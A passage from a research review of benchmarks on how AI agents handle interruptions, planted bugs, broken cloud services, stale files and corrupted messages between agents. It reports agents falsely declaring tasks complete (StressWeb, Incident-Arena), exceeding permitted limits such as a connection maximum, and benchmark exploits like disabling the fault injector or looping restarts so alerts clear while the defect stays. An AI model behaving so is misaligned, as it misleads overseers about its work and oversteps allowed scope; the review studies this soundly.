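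Other interruptions include low-battery warnings, lost connections, update prompts and app crashes. After every action, the software checks whether the screen shows the desired final state, so the agent can use any sequence of actions to reach it. The last column of the table gives the "robust success rate", which is the share of the tasks an agent solved without an interruption that it also solved with one.

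| Model | No interruption | Interruption | Robust success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 39.6% |

The robust success rate makes the interruptions look more harmful than they were. GPT-4o solved 105 tasks without interruptions and 92 with them, but only 70 in both conditions. It solved 35 tasks only without interruptions and 22 only with them. Those 22 are probably due to ordinary variation between runs, and so are many of the 35. The net fall of 13 tasks is a better estimate of the harm.

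When a dialog offered a choice such as "Install Now" or "Close", agents typically closed it and carried on. Chen and colleagues then removed the option to close the dialog, so the agent had to complete the detour and return to its original task. The robust success rate fell from 96% to 41% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 82% to 9% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B.

*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnTrap, which covers 236 Android tasks and ten kinds of trap. A trap has a 16% chance of occurring at each step, but only one can occur per run, and never in the last fifth of the normal step limit. Agents get 15% more steps to give them time to recover. Pop-ups come from a separate app that draws over the screen. To redirect the agent, the software presses the Home button or opens the list of recent apps. To simulate a freeze, it discards the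 agent's actions for up to a quarter of the step limit.

Gan and colleagues tested 16 models. The table shows results for five of them and a human baseline. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| | No trap | Pop-up | Part of screen hidden | Frozen screen | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.1% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 66.1% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
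| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 68.6% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 69.5% | 60.2% | 67.8% | 55.5% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 26.3% |

A single press of the Home button or the recent-apps button lowered the success rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro by about 11 points each, even though reopening the app undoes it. Smaller disturbances often had less effect. When the software moved Claude's taps by 20 to 50 pixels in each direction, its success rate fell by 4 points. When it showed Claude false button labels for one step, such as "Delete" for "Save", the rate fell by 2 points, a drop that could be due to chance with 236 tasks. Each agent gets three attempts at a task, so a user who runs it once would see more failures.

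OSWorld-Noisy, part of *ENVS* (2026), interrupts desktop tasks by simulating a second user who briefly uses other programs while the agent works. The simulated user never types into windows it didn't open or touches files that affect the score, and the agent can recover from each interruption in a few actions, so the task stays solvable, as in AnTrap.

### What fixed screenshots can't test

It takes less work to show a model recorded screenshots and ask for the next action. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,318 tasks from websites and Windows programs, 200 of which include an anomaly. The seven kinds of anomaly are failed actions, login pages, CAPTCHAs, advertisements, cookie notices, slow pages and lost connections. The model can click, type, wait or ask a person for help, and a task counts as solved only if every action and location matches the recording.

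UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 21.6% of normal tasks and 4.7% of those with an anomaly, and CogAgent-9B solved 14.4% and 2.1%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved none of the tasks with an anomaly, but they also solved at most 1.3% of the normal ones, because they rarely identified the right place on the screen. GPT-4o's score of zero is therefore a poor measure of how it handles anomalies, and it chose the right action almost as often in tasks with an anomaly (55%) as in normal ones (56%).

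Fixed screenshots can test whether a model can identify a cookie notice and what to click, but not what happens when the model departs from the recording, because the next screenshot is the same whatever it does. A model that closes an advertisement in an unexpected but valid way gets no credit, and one that makes a mistake never has to deal with the consequences.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached an unexpected login page on 58.com and chose to click "58.com". Yang and colleagues predict an endless loop of redirections, which is plausible, but only a live test could show whether the agent would get stuck or try something else after the second loop. They acknowledge the limits of a single recorded route and plan a live version.

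### Missing the change or responding badly

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating agents that miss a change from agents that notice it and respond badly. The team built ten websites with 149 tasks and made six altered versions of each site. In two of these versions, some buttons need a double click instead of a single one, but only one version displays this instruction on the page. The table gives the average share of checkpoints, or intermediate goals, that eight models reached.

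| Version of the website | Checkpoints reached |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 54% |
| Hidden or broken-up text in the page's code | 50% |
| Text resized, elements moved or rotated | 46% |
| Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46% |
| Pop-ups | 43% |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31% |
| Double click needed, without a notice | 26% |

The double-click rule lowered scores by 28 points without the notice and 23 with it. Some agents may have overlooked the notice, but many probably had the information and didn't use it. If agents had failed only because they didn't know the rule, the notice should have removed nearly all of the loss. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 10 points and barely raised GLM-4.6V's. Human testers reached every checkpoint in both versions, in fewer than eight steps on average. GPT-5.2 averaged 96 steps without the notice, close to the limit of 100.

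Agents were also poor at noticing that their actions had failed. In the worst case, they claimed success on 5.3 times as many tasks as they had completed. Bai and colleagues found the largest gaps between claimed and actual success on the double-click sites, where a single click selects the button and so appears to do something.

Across these studies, agents handle changes that don't require a new plan, such as a renamed parameter in an up-to-date tool list, a slightly misplaced tap or a dialog with a "Close" button. They do much worse when a change does require one. An error page or a sudden return to the home screen is hard to miss, so most failures after one probably come from a bad response. When the page looks normal, as with slow scripts or a click that only selects a button, it is more likely that the agent didn't notice the change.

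An agent may respond well to a fault at first and still make a mistake afterwards. In one D-GARA run, GPT-4o recognised that an app had crashed, reopened it and returned to the search page. It then pressed the search button without retyping the search term, because its record showed that it had already entered the term. But the crash had cleared the search box, and the app had filled it with a suggestion.

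Training results from Gan and colleagues also suggest that agents find it harder to regain their place after an interruption than to deal with the interruption. Training GUI-Owl-7B on tasks with pop-ups raised its success on such tasks from 43.2% to 54.2%. The same amount of training on tasks with redirections raised its success on those from 26.3% to only 29.2%, although both kinds of training improved its success on ordinary tasks by about six points.

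## Damaged files, code and services: finding the cause

An agent can get past many faults without knowing their cause. If a flight search times out and the next call works, the agent can book the flight whether the cause was an overloaded server or a loose cable. But a corrupted file, a bug in a program or a wrong setting in a running service usually stays there until someone changes it, so the agent has to find the fault before it can repair it.

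In most tests of this kind, the agent's task is to make the repair, so it knows from the start that something is wrong. Researchers have done much less testing of agents that run into damage nobody has mentioned while doing something else.

### Bugs planted in working code

In *Breakpoint*, Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025) had one model break programs and other models repair them. They made 930 repair tasks from 30 popular Python projects whose tests all originally passed. In some tasks, they deleted the body of a function (a named piece of a program that does one job) and told the solver which function it was. In the others, o4-mini rewrote a function to contain a subtle bug. It was told to keep the code valid, leave no comments that gave the bug away, and make the error hard to trace from the failing tests. It could check up to five versions against the tests before submitting one.

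A solver trying to fix a planted bug is told which tests fail but not which function is broken. By default, it gets 16 tool calls to search and read the code and four repair attempts, with an error report after each attempt. To succeed, it has to make all the tests pass and change the function that o4-mini broke. The second condition prevents cheating, but it also means that a solver fails if it finds a legitimate fix somewhere else.

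Hariharan and colleagues control the difficulty by choosing longer functions, choosing functions that more of the program depends on, or breaking several related functions at once. They measure a function's centrality as

*H*(*f*) = Σ 1 ÷ (number of steps from *g* to *f*)

where the sum covers every other function *g* that reaches *f* through a chain of calls. If two functions call *f* directly and four others reach it in two steps, *H* is 2 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 4. Among the deleted functions, an increase of one standard deviation in length lowered the odds of success by about 55%, and the same increase in centrality lowered them by about 20%. A task with an even chance of success would fall to about 31% or 44%. The paper's appendix counts the steps in the opposite direction, so it is unclear which version of centrality produced this result. Neither measure clearly predicted difficulty when the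 solver had to find the bug itself.

The best models solved up to 55% of the simpler tasks. o4-mini solved none of the tasks with four related functions broken at once, even with 32 tool calls and eight attempts. Much of the difficulty was in finding the bug. Solvers that found at least one broken function repaired the program in 59% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. Error reports helped mainly with deleted functions, where the second attempt often did better than the first, and barely helped solvers that were still looking for the bug.

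These rates are out of date because o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o are all old models. The method is still useful, since a tester can make the tasks harder just by breaking more functions.

### Breaking a cloud service

A running service is harder to diagnose than a program that isn't running, because the cause can also be its settings, its hardware or a surge of customers. Benchmarks for diagnosing services usually run an application made of many small services on Kubernetes, which starts, connects and restarts programs across a group of servers.

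AIOpsLab and ITBench are two of the earlier benchmarks. *AOI* (2026), a study that uses failed diagnoses as training material, counts 86 scenarios in AIOpsLab. The agent has to detect a fault in 32 of them, locate it in 28, name its root cause in 13 and repair it in 13. An average score over all 86 is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent repairs faults.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object in *SREGym* to benchmarks that take their faults from chaos-engineering tools. Such a tool can kill a program, drop network traffic or slow a processor, but these are symptoms without an underlying defect, and the only fix is to stop the tool. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent can find the fault injector and switch it off. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, it can also clear the alert by restarting programs in a loop, which leaves the defect in place. SREGym's 90 problems use real defects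 instead, such as a wrong network port, a bug or a disk that fails to read some of its data.

The objection makes sense, because chaos tools test the service itself. Testing an agent requires a fault that persists despite the service's own safeguards, so the agent has something to repair.

Finding the cause also needs its own score. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* awards 0.2 points for detecting the fault, 0.3 for naming its cause, 0.3 for fixing it and 0.2 for causing no new problems. An agent that fixes the fault after a completely wrong diagnosis gets 0.7, and so does one that names the cause but fixes nothing. The tester has to report the four scores separately to distinguish these agents.

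### Finding the fault and fixing it

Clark and colleagues ask each agent for a written diagnosis and then a repair. A model judge compares the diagnosis with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the judge agreed closely with a human expert (κ = 0.90). In the table, Stratus is an agent built for this work, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents.

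| Agent and model | Found the cause | Repaired the service | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

Agents repaired the service more often after a correct diagnosis, but 16% to 32% of successful repairs, depending on the agent, followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy. In other runs, it saw that its first fix had failed and changed its theory, so a wrong recorded diagnosis doesn't prove that the agent never found the cause.

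Clark and colleagues then added brief, harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system. All four agents found the cause less often, by 2 to 11 points, because they tended to blame the first oddity they saw. The repair rate fell by 17 points for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hardly changed for the others.

The gap between diagnosis and repair also depends on the kind of fault. On 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, Claude Code found the cause in 74.5% of runs and repaired the service in 71.6%. On 13 problems with kinds of failure missing from those benchmarks, it found the cause in 38.5% of runs but repaired the service in 74.4%. When a disk returned read errors, for example, neither Claude Code nor Stratus ever proposed checking the disk. Both attributed the failure to the application's error handling.

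*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays recorded evidence from 754 faults. The eleven models it tested could identify the faulty component and the type of fault without gathering all the evidence for that conclusion. An agent can also name the right cause and still not fix the fault. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another study, R2Act, models chose an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

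Fu and colleagues tested newer models on 20 repair tasks, including problems in a real online shop and a real business-management program. Each agent had an hour. To pass, it had to restore normal service under continuing traffic, change nothing outside its permitted scope, and make a repair that survived a restart or a return of the fault's trigger. Across all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. The best single configuration passed 64.3% of its runs.

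The benchmark records whether the agent took every action in the reference repair, but it doesn't grade the diagnosis. Agents took all of these actions in 1,638 of 2,967 runs, but only 966 of those runs passed. In 340 of the others, the agent declared success while the service still wasn't working properly, often because the fault had left a backlog or duplicate records. In another 329, the agent broke a safety rule, for instance by raising a connection limit to the right value and then past the permitted maximum.

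About 65% of the failed runs never contained the full repair, so the counts don't quite support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that the main obstacle is knowing when to stop. The problem is clearest in tasks with several faults, where agents carried out only part of the repair in 595 runs and declared the job complete in 549 of them. Only 15 of the 595 passed. Current models perform far better than o4-mini, but they still tend to stop after finding some of the damage.

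In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) had agents monitor a live service without telling them when faults began. About 60 faults occurred over an hour, with around six active at a time, and the agent read the accumulated alerts every two minutes. The best method at locating faults, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, identified the exact service and component at fault in 49.1% of cases but repaired only 1.7%. A fixed set of rules with no language model had the highest repair rate, 2.4%.

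Time pressure probably explains much of this. Each fault disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes, and a repair counted only if the agent finished it before then. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service, tried three changes that didn't help, and reached the right one about two minutes before the deadline, too late for it to take effect. A simpler agent handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish in shorter runs with five faults, but none in the full test. The shorter runs also differed in other ways. Tian and colleagues used only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results don't show what the strongest models would do.

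### Damage that nobody mentions

Even in SRE-Marathon, the agent's job is to look for faults. An agent adding a feature to a program has no such instruction and may unknowingly build on a damaged file. Most studies of silent faults don't cover this case. Kraishan, for example, corrupts only the tool's reply and leaves the underlying data intact, so an agent can catch the error by rereading the data. If the file itself is damaged, rereading it returns the same wrong contents.

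The closest direct test is *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026). While an agent repairs a bug in a real project, the researchers' software inserts a harmful edit into the code the agent is working on. The software tries to apply the edit when the agent reads or changes the surrounding code, up to three times. The edit changes seven lines on average and looks plausible. Tan and colleagues check that the project's official repair works without the edit and fails with it, so the agent can't succeed by ignoring the edit and writing the standard repair.

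In the main experiment, a simulated user also sends a message about the change. The average success rate across nine models fell by 7.7 points. Tan and colleagues also tried the edit without a message on four of the models. The table shows the share of 200 tasks solved.

| Model | No edit | Silent edit | Edit with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.0% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
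| GLM 5.1 | 70.5% | 66.5% | 69.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 67.0% | 64.5% |

Only MiniMax M2.7's losses are clearly larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The message didn't reliably help, perhaps because it presents the edit as the user's own work and doesn't warn that the code is wrong. An agent may defer to the user even after seeing the problem. In 63.3% of the failures Tan and colleagues examined, the harmful behaviour was still in the code at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 left it there in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replaced it with something that was also wrong. Harmless edits lowered the average by 0.1 points, so the interruption itself did little damage.

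In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes on 17 coding agents. They saved an agent's state partway through a task and continued from that point twice, once with a change and once without. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 62.01% to 18.33%.

Most of these changes are legitimate updates, such as a colleague's new code or a revised goal, rather than damage, and the agent receives some of them as messages. The scoring is strict. One GPT-5.6 Sol run failed even though its program passed the original checks, because the agent hadn't consulted the current evidence again after its last edit and had changed more code than allowed. The fall of more than 40 points therefore overstates how often a change leads to broken code. Noticing the change was also only part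 of the difficulty. Huang and colleagues gave five of the agents a notice of the change and a fresh view of the current state, and removed the earlier conversation. The share of cases in which an agent succeeded both with and without the change, or finished before it, rose by only 6 to 9 points.

A file can also change after the agent has read it. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026), an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent tells a customer with an order of 60 that shipping isn't free. To measure the effect of such changes, the researchers put a false fact into a document and restored the original as soon as the agent had read it. Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered all 40 questions correctly when nothing changed, but only 15 to 24 when the false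 fact remained in their working text. An alert that the file had changed raised the scores to between 23 and 31. All three models got all 40 right when the agent software tracked the change and either corrected the old text or removed it and told the agent to read the file again.

Some agent software already does part of this. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a program that stores a fingerprint of each file the agent reads. If the file has changed when the agent tries to edit it, the program blocks the edit and returns the error "File Modified Since Read". This turns a silent fault into an explicit one, which agents handle much better. But the check runs only when the agent edits that file, so it wouldn't have helped the customer with the shipping question. It also can't catch damage that was there before the agent first read the file.

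Agents may work around damage they weren't asked to repair and leave it unfixed. *Kepler* (2026) describes an accidental case from a project on puzzle games, in which a search tool supplied to the agents crashed every time they called it. The agents wrote their own search programs and kept solving the games. Their scores stayed high, none of the project's integrity checks reported a problem, and the tool stayed broken for five games. The project has since added a test that runs every tool and fails if one crashes.

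## Faults in model replies and in messages between agents

Faults can occur inside an agent system as well as outside it, where a file may be damaged or a flight search may break. The agent software depends on replies from a language model, which often runs on another company's servers. When several agents share a job, each also depends on messages from the others.

A model's reply normally contains text, tool calls or both. It can be empty because a safety filter blocked it, or stop halfway because it reached a length limit. It can also contain garbled characters, or be a web page with an error message instead of the expected format. The model might catch a bad tool result, but it can't catch these faults because it has already finished writing. Unless the agent software detects the fault, the next model call has to work with the faulty reply.

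### Damaging the model's reply

AgentChaos alters a model's replies before they reach the agent software. The software-engineering conference ASE accepted the paper behind it in 2026. While the agent is running, the tool modifies the component that sends web requests, and it logs both the original and altered replies, according to AgentChaos' project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*. The evaluation excludes runs in which the planned fault never fired, according to the research group's code page, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*.

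The tool's ready-made faults build on six basic ones: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30% of its length, garbled characters and the wrong format. Each can affect the text or the tool calls, on any of the tool's four schedules. Another eight faults are compound scenarios, such as a delay followed by an error, and nine vary the point in the run at which the fault occurs. This gives

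6 × 2 × 4 + 8 + 9 = 65

The researchers tested four multi-agent systems. MapCoder passes a programming problem down a line of five agents, from planning to debugging. In MAD, four agents debate an answer; in AutoGen, two agents converse; and in EvoMAC, four agents revise their work in rounds. IntelligentDDS rebuilt all four systems on one toolkit, so differences between toolkits can't explain the results. The table shows each system's average loss, in percentage points, across the fault configurations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

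| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder lost the most with every model. In the table, EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with the other three models, which contradicts the claim in AgentChaos that the whole ranking is identical for all four. The gaps among MAD, AutoGen and EvoMAC are at most six points, so their order means little.

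A fifth system, the single agent Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points, but it was tested on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The loss may be small because Mini-SE solved few of those tasks to begin with.

MapCoder's design probably explains its losses. Later agents build on earlier agents' work, so early mistakes carry through the pipeline. According to AgentChaos, a single early fault lowered success in pipeline systems by up to 84 points. The schedules also do more damage to a short pipeline. If each of the five agents makes one model call, a fault in the first three calls damages three of the five stages.

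### Harmful and hard to diagnose

Truncation did more damage than any other basic fault. Agent software usually detects server errors and tries again, but it can accept a truncated or empty reply as complete. Garbled characters lowered success by less than 7 points. A model can often understand text with a few garbled characters, but it can't recover the missing 70% of a plan. This small drop from garbling doesn't fit the claim by AgentChaos that altered values are the most dangerous faults in practice.

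Some truncation is easy to detect because a model service can mark a reply that it cut off at a length limit. One of the compound faults includes this mark. Agent software that checks for it can ask the model to continue or start again. The mark won't help if the connection breaks or another program loses part of the text.

Finding the cause of a failure afterwards is difficult. The diagnosis methods that AgentChaos tested identified the right fault in fewer than 53% of cases and the right step in fewer than 56%. When the fault was truncation, they identified it only 4.3% of the time. An engineer who sees a poor plan in the log may well blame the model rather than the fault.

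Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found diagnosis even harder in *When Agentic Executions Fail*. They collected 275 logs from five multi-agent systems, all running Qwen3.5-9B. The logs covered ten types of fault, including delayed messages and tasks sent to the wrong agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right type in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing. No method they tested got both the type and the location right in more than 22% of cases.

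Part of the difficulty is missing information. A log may record which agent received a task but not which one should have. When Zhang and colleagues added the log of a clean run with the same input, detection of oversized replies improved by up to 55 points, but the models still failed to recognise when a safety check had let through a request it should have blocked. Delays between agents were also hard to detect because the receiving agent's working time varied so much. The injector added 15 seconds, but the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower.

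### A plan cut short

A truncated plan can cause harm without raising an error. Suppose a customer wants to fly home two days later than planned, and a planning agent sends a booking agent this 105-character message: "Cancel the 3 June return flight once you have booked the 5 June one, and keep the customer's window seat."

If a fault keeps only the first 30% of the message, the booking agent receives the 31 characters "Cancel the 3 June return flight". Apart from the missing full stop, this looks like a complete instruction. The booking agent cancels the flight, and the airline's tool correctly reports success. A checking agent compares the reservation with the instruction the booking agent received, finds that they match, and approves the work. The last agent tells the customer that everything is done.

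Every tool worked and every agent followed the message it received, but the customer has no flight home. Reading the reservation back would catch a false success report from a tool, but it doesn't catch this mistake because the reservation matches the shortened instruction. The checking agent could catch it if it also had the customer's original request. Alternatively, the agent software could reject any rebooking plan that doesn't specify a new flight.

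### Messages lost, altered or incomplete

*When Messages Go Wrong* is the largest of these studies of messages between agents. It divides communication faults and their effects into 29 categories. Twenty are causes in the network, from corrupted bits to expired deadlines. Seven describe the message as the receiving agent sees it: late, missing, altered in meaning, incomplete or unreadable, repeated, outdated or out of order, or wrongly structured. The last two are consequences, in which the work breaks down or agents accept wrong information.

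Separating causes from symptoms is useful because one cause can produce several symptoms. A fixed network delay led to a late message in 58% of runs and a timeout in 42%. Of the 3,600 runs with a network fault, 36% had no recorded symptom. Testers can therefore learn more about agents by altering messages directly than by disturbing the network, which may not affect what the agents receive.

The main experiment did this on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B in three layouts:

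- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker and checks the evidence that comes back.
- **Flat:** the sequential layout, plus a direct copy of the worker's evidence to the final agent.

Each combination of task, model and layout ran three times without a fault and three times with each of six faults. The fault-free runs went through the same interceptor, which left their messages unchanged. Faults reached their target in 15,882 runs, and 80% of those failed.

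The researchers also compared the effects of losing a message at different stages. This table shows how often DeepSeek V4 Flash still completed the website-administration tasks it had completed in the matching clean runs.

| Layout | Request lost | Tool result lost | Final evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

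Losing a tool result did limited harm because the worker was still using its tools and could often get the data again. In the sequential and hierarchical layouts, 82 of 110 runs received a later copy of the data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later copy failed. The worker had stopped using its tools by the time it handed over its final evidence, so if that message was lost, only the flat layout's direct copy could replace it.

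However, no stage is always the most dangerous. On the forum, software-repair and office tasks, every matched run failed after losing a request or a tool result, because the agents never recovered the missing information. Agents in the flat layout still completed many of those tasks when only the final evidence was lost.

### When failure is silent

Of 8,335 failed runs with complete records of how the agents handled the fault, 20.7% failed silently, meaning that the agents kept working with no immediate rejection or stop. The share was 76.2% when a message arrived without some of its content, 26.3% when its meaning had changed and 10.0% when it was out of date. It was zero when the final evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. These figures don't directly cover the airline example, because the experiment removed content only from the worker's final evidence, not from the planner's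 instructions.

Some of these failures would not have bothered a user. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message missing three required fields, but the final answer was still correct. The run counted as a failure because the scoring also required the right supporting evidence. This rule makes sense where someone has to audit the work, but the resulting failure rates overstate how often users would get a wrong answer.

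The same rule may explain a strange result in the software-repair tasks. In the flat layout, missing content made 100% of runs fail, while altered meaning made only 3.1% fail. On shopping tasks, altered meaning made 99.6% of runs fail, compared with 53.0% for missing content.

### Which protections worked

*When Messages Go Wrong* tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. The first resends missing messages and discards duplicates. It raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when messages disappeared or arrived twice, but did little when messages had bad content. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't. It raised the success rate from 56% to 100% when content was missing, and from 50% to 100% when the evidence described the wrong item. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, 72 succeeded with resending and the other 34 with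 checking.

These perfect scores come from a narrow set of tasks in which the software had information about what valid evidence should contain. On forum tasks with missing content, checking raised the success rate from 44% to 78%, the same as in clean runs.

Checking also needs an undamaged source. The combined protections rescued all 18 sequential runs when the fault affected only the first delivery of the evidence, but none when it also affected every new delivery. The flat layout completed all 18 runs in both situations by using its direct copy of the evidence, but none once the fault reached that copy too.

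In clean runs, fetching the evidence again only after a failed check saved two web requests compared with fetching it every time, or about 13% to 15% of the total, and success didn't change.

### Bad instructions and misplaced trust

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of faults, with 15 types in seven classes. Four classes affect a single agent's planning, memory, reasoning or actions. The other three affect how agents work together, through their assigned roles, the user's instructions or their messages to each other. The injector rewrites prompts, alters outputs or redirects messages. The score is the number of tasks completed with a fault divided by the number completed without one.

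Jia and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 in MetaGPT, a pipeline that writes code; Table-Critic, in which a judge can send answers about tables back for correction; and Camel, a pair of agents that shop online. Faulty plans lowered MetaGPT's score to as low as 44%, while Table-Critic stayed above 89%. They could test repeated, circular and misdirected messages only in MetaGPT, which still scored above 93% because its software filters out such messages before an agent reads them.

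In one test, agents were told to trust others unconditionally and then given work with errors inserted. MetaGPT's score fell to zero. Table-Critic scored 71% with DeepSeek-V3 but 6% with GPT-5, because GPT-5 obeyed the instruction to trust and DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. This shows that a safeguard can fail when a highly obedient model is told not to use it, but not that weaker models are generally more robust.

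Some of the faults in users' instructions are also questionable. One example asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100, with a maximum discount of $5. An agent can satisfy this request by taking $5 off every such order, though Jia and colleagues call it contradictory. If agents are graded with the original tests, one that follows the altered request fails.

### Arrangement or model?

In two of these studies, the arrangement of the agents mattered more than the choice of model. With AgentChaos, MapCoder lost at least 22 points more on HumanEval than any other multi-agent system, whichever model it used. Changing the model altered each system's loss by less than 7 points. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, switching to the flat layout turned 19% to 27% of failed runs into successes in a matched comparison, while switching models did so for 0.2% to 4.5%.

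There is good evidence that a system needs another way to obtain lost information, but weaker evidence that one layout is generally better than another. Across all faults, the flat layout completed 53% of runs and the other two about 3% each, but five of the six faults affected the one handoff that the flat layout's direct copy bypasses, and the injector left that copy intact. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced its evidence, the layouts differed by less than one percentage point. AgentChaos included only one pipeline, MapCoder, among its multi-agent systems, so its result may be partly due to MapCoder's other features. In MAS-FIRE, each system did a different kind of task, and the largest gap between models was 64 points.

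The name of a layout is also a poor guide to how well it tolerates faults. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put mistakes into agents' replies and found that performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchical structure, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two others. Their hierarchy has one agent above two that exchange messages with each other, so one can correct the other's mistakes. The hierarchy in *When Messages Go Wrong* has only one worker, and when its final evidence disappeared, no other agent had a copy.

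These studies also do not show that the choice of model is unimportant. No model can use evidence that never reaches it, so a better model can do little to help in tests that delete messages. A stronger model might well be better at noticing that a plan is incomplete, but none of the studies tested the newest Claude or GPT models.

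## Model size, reasoning, agent software and training

Researchers have tried to help agents cope with broken tools by choosing larger models, choosing models that reason at length, changing the agent software, or training models on failures. Few of them changed only one thing at a time, so many of the gains they report have more than one possible cause.

### Larger models

Zhu and colleagues compared the ToolMaze scores of six open-weight models with the models' total number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. If *N* is that total, their two fitted lines are

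success without faults = *a* + 17.85 × log₁₀ *N*

recovery rate = *b* + 4.88 × log₁₀ *N*

where *a* and *b* are constants. Tenfold more parameters therefore went with 17.85 more percentage points of success on fault-free tasks but only 4.88 more points of recovery. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery is a distinct ability that scaling leaves unaddressed, although it does rise with size in their own fit.

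Six models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them. The models come from four developers, who trained them in different ways, and dropping one model could change either slope a lot. Only Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-397B belong to the same generation of one family. The larger has about 11 times as many parameters, so the fitted line predicts that its completion rate on fault-free tasks will be about 19 percentage points higher, but it completed 42.0% of them and the smaller model completed 41.5%.

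Recovery in this pair doesn't follow the fitted pattern either. The recovery rate for permanent explicit errors was 22.9% for the smaller model and 28.4% for the larger one. With a warning about faulty tools, the rates were 26.5% and 33.6%. The larger model recovered more often but had almost the same ordinary success rate, the reverse of the overall result. But without the warning, it completed fewer tasks with silent transient faults (3.25%, compared with 6.25% for the smaller model), so this one pair doesn't establish a general rule about size.

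Total size is also a crude measure. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion of its parameters at a time, fewer than Qwen3.6-27B, which uses all of its 27 billion. The two had nearly the same success rate without faults.

Iannillo and colleagues avoided the differences between families by comparing gpt-oss-20B with gpt-oss-120B. Each model attempted 25 tasks three times with each of three kinds of agent software. It did so under three conditions: connected directly to the tools, connected through an injector that changed nothing, and connected through an injector that caused faults. The experiment therefore had

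2 models × 3 kinds of software × 3 conditions × 25 tasks × 3 repeats = 1,350 runs

The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. Most of the faults were permanent errors. A judge model scored each finished run five times, and the median became the run's score. Unfinished runs with faults scored zero.

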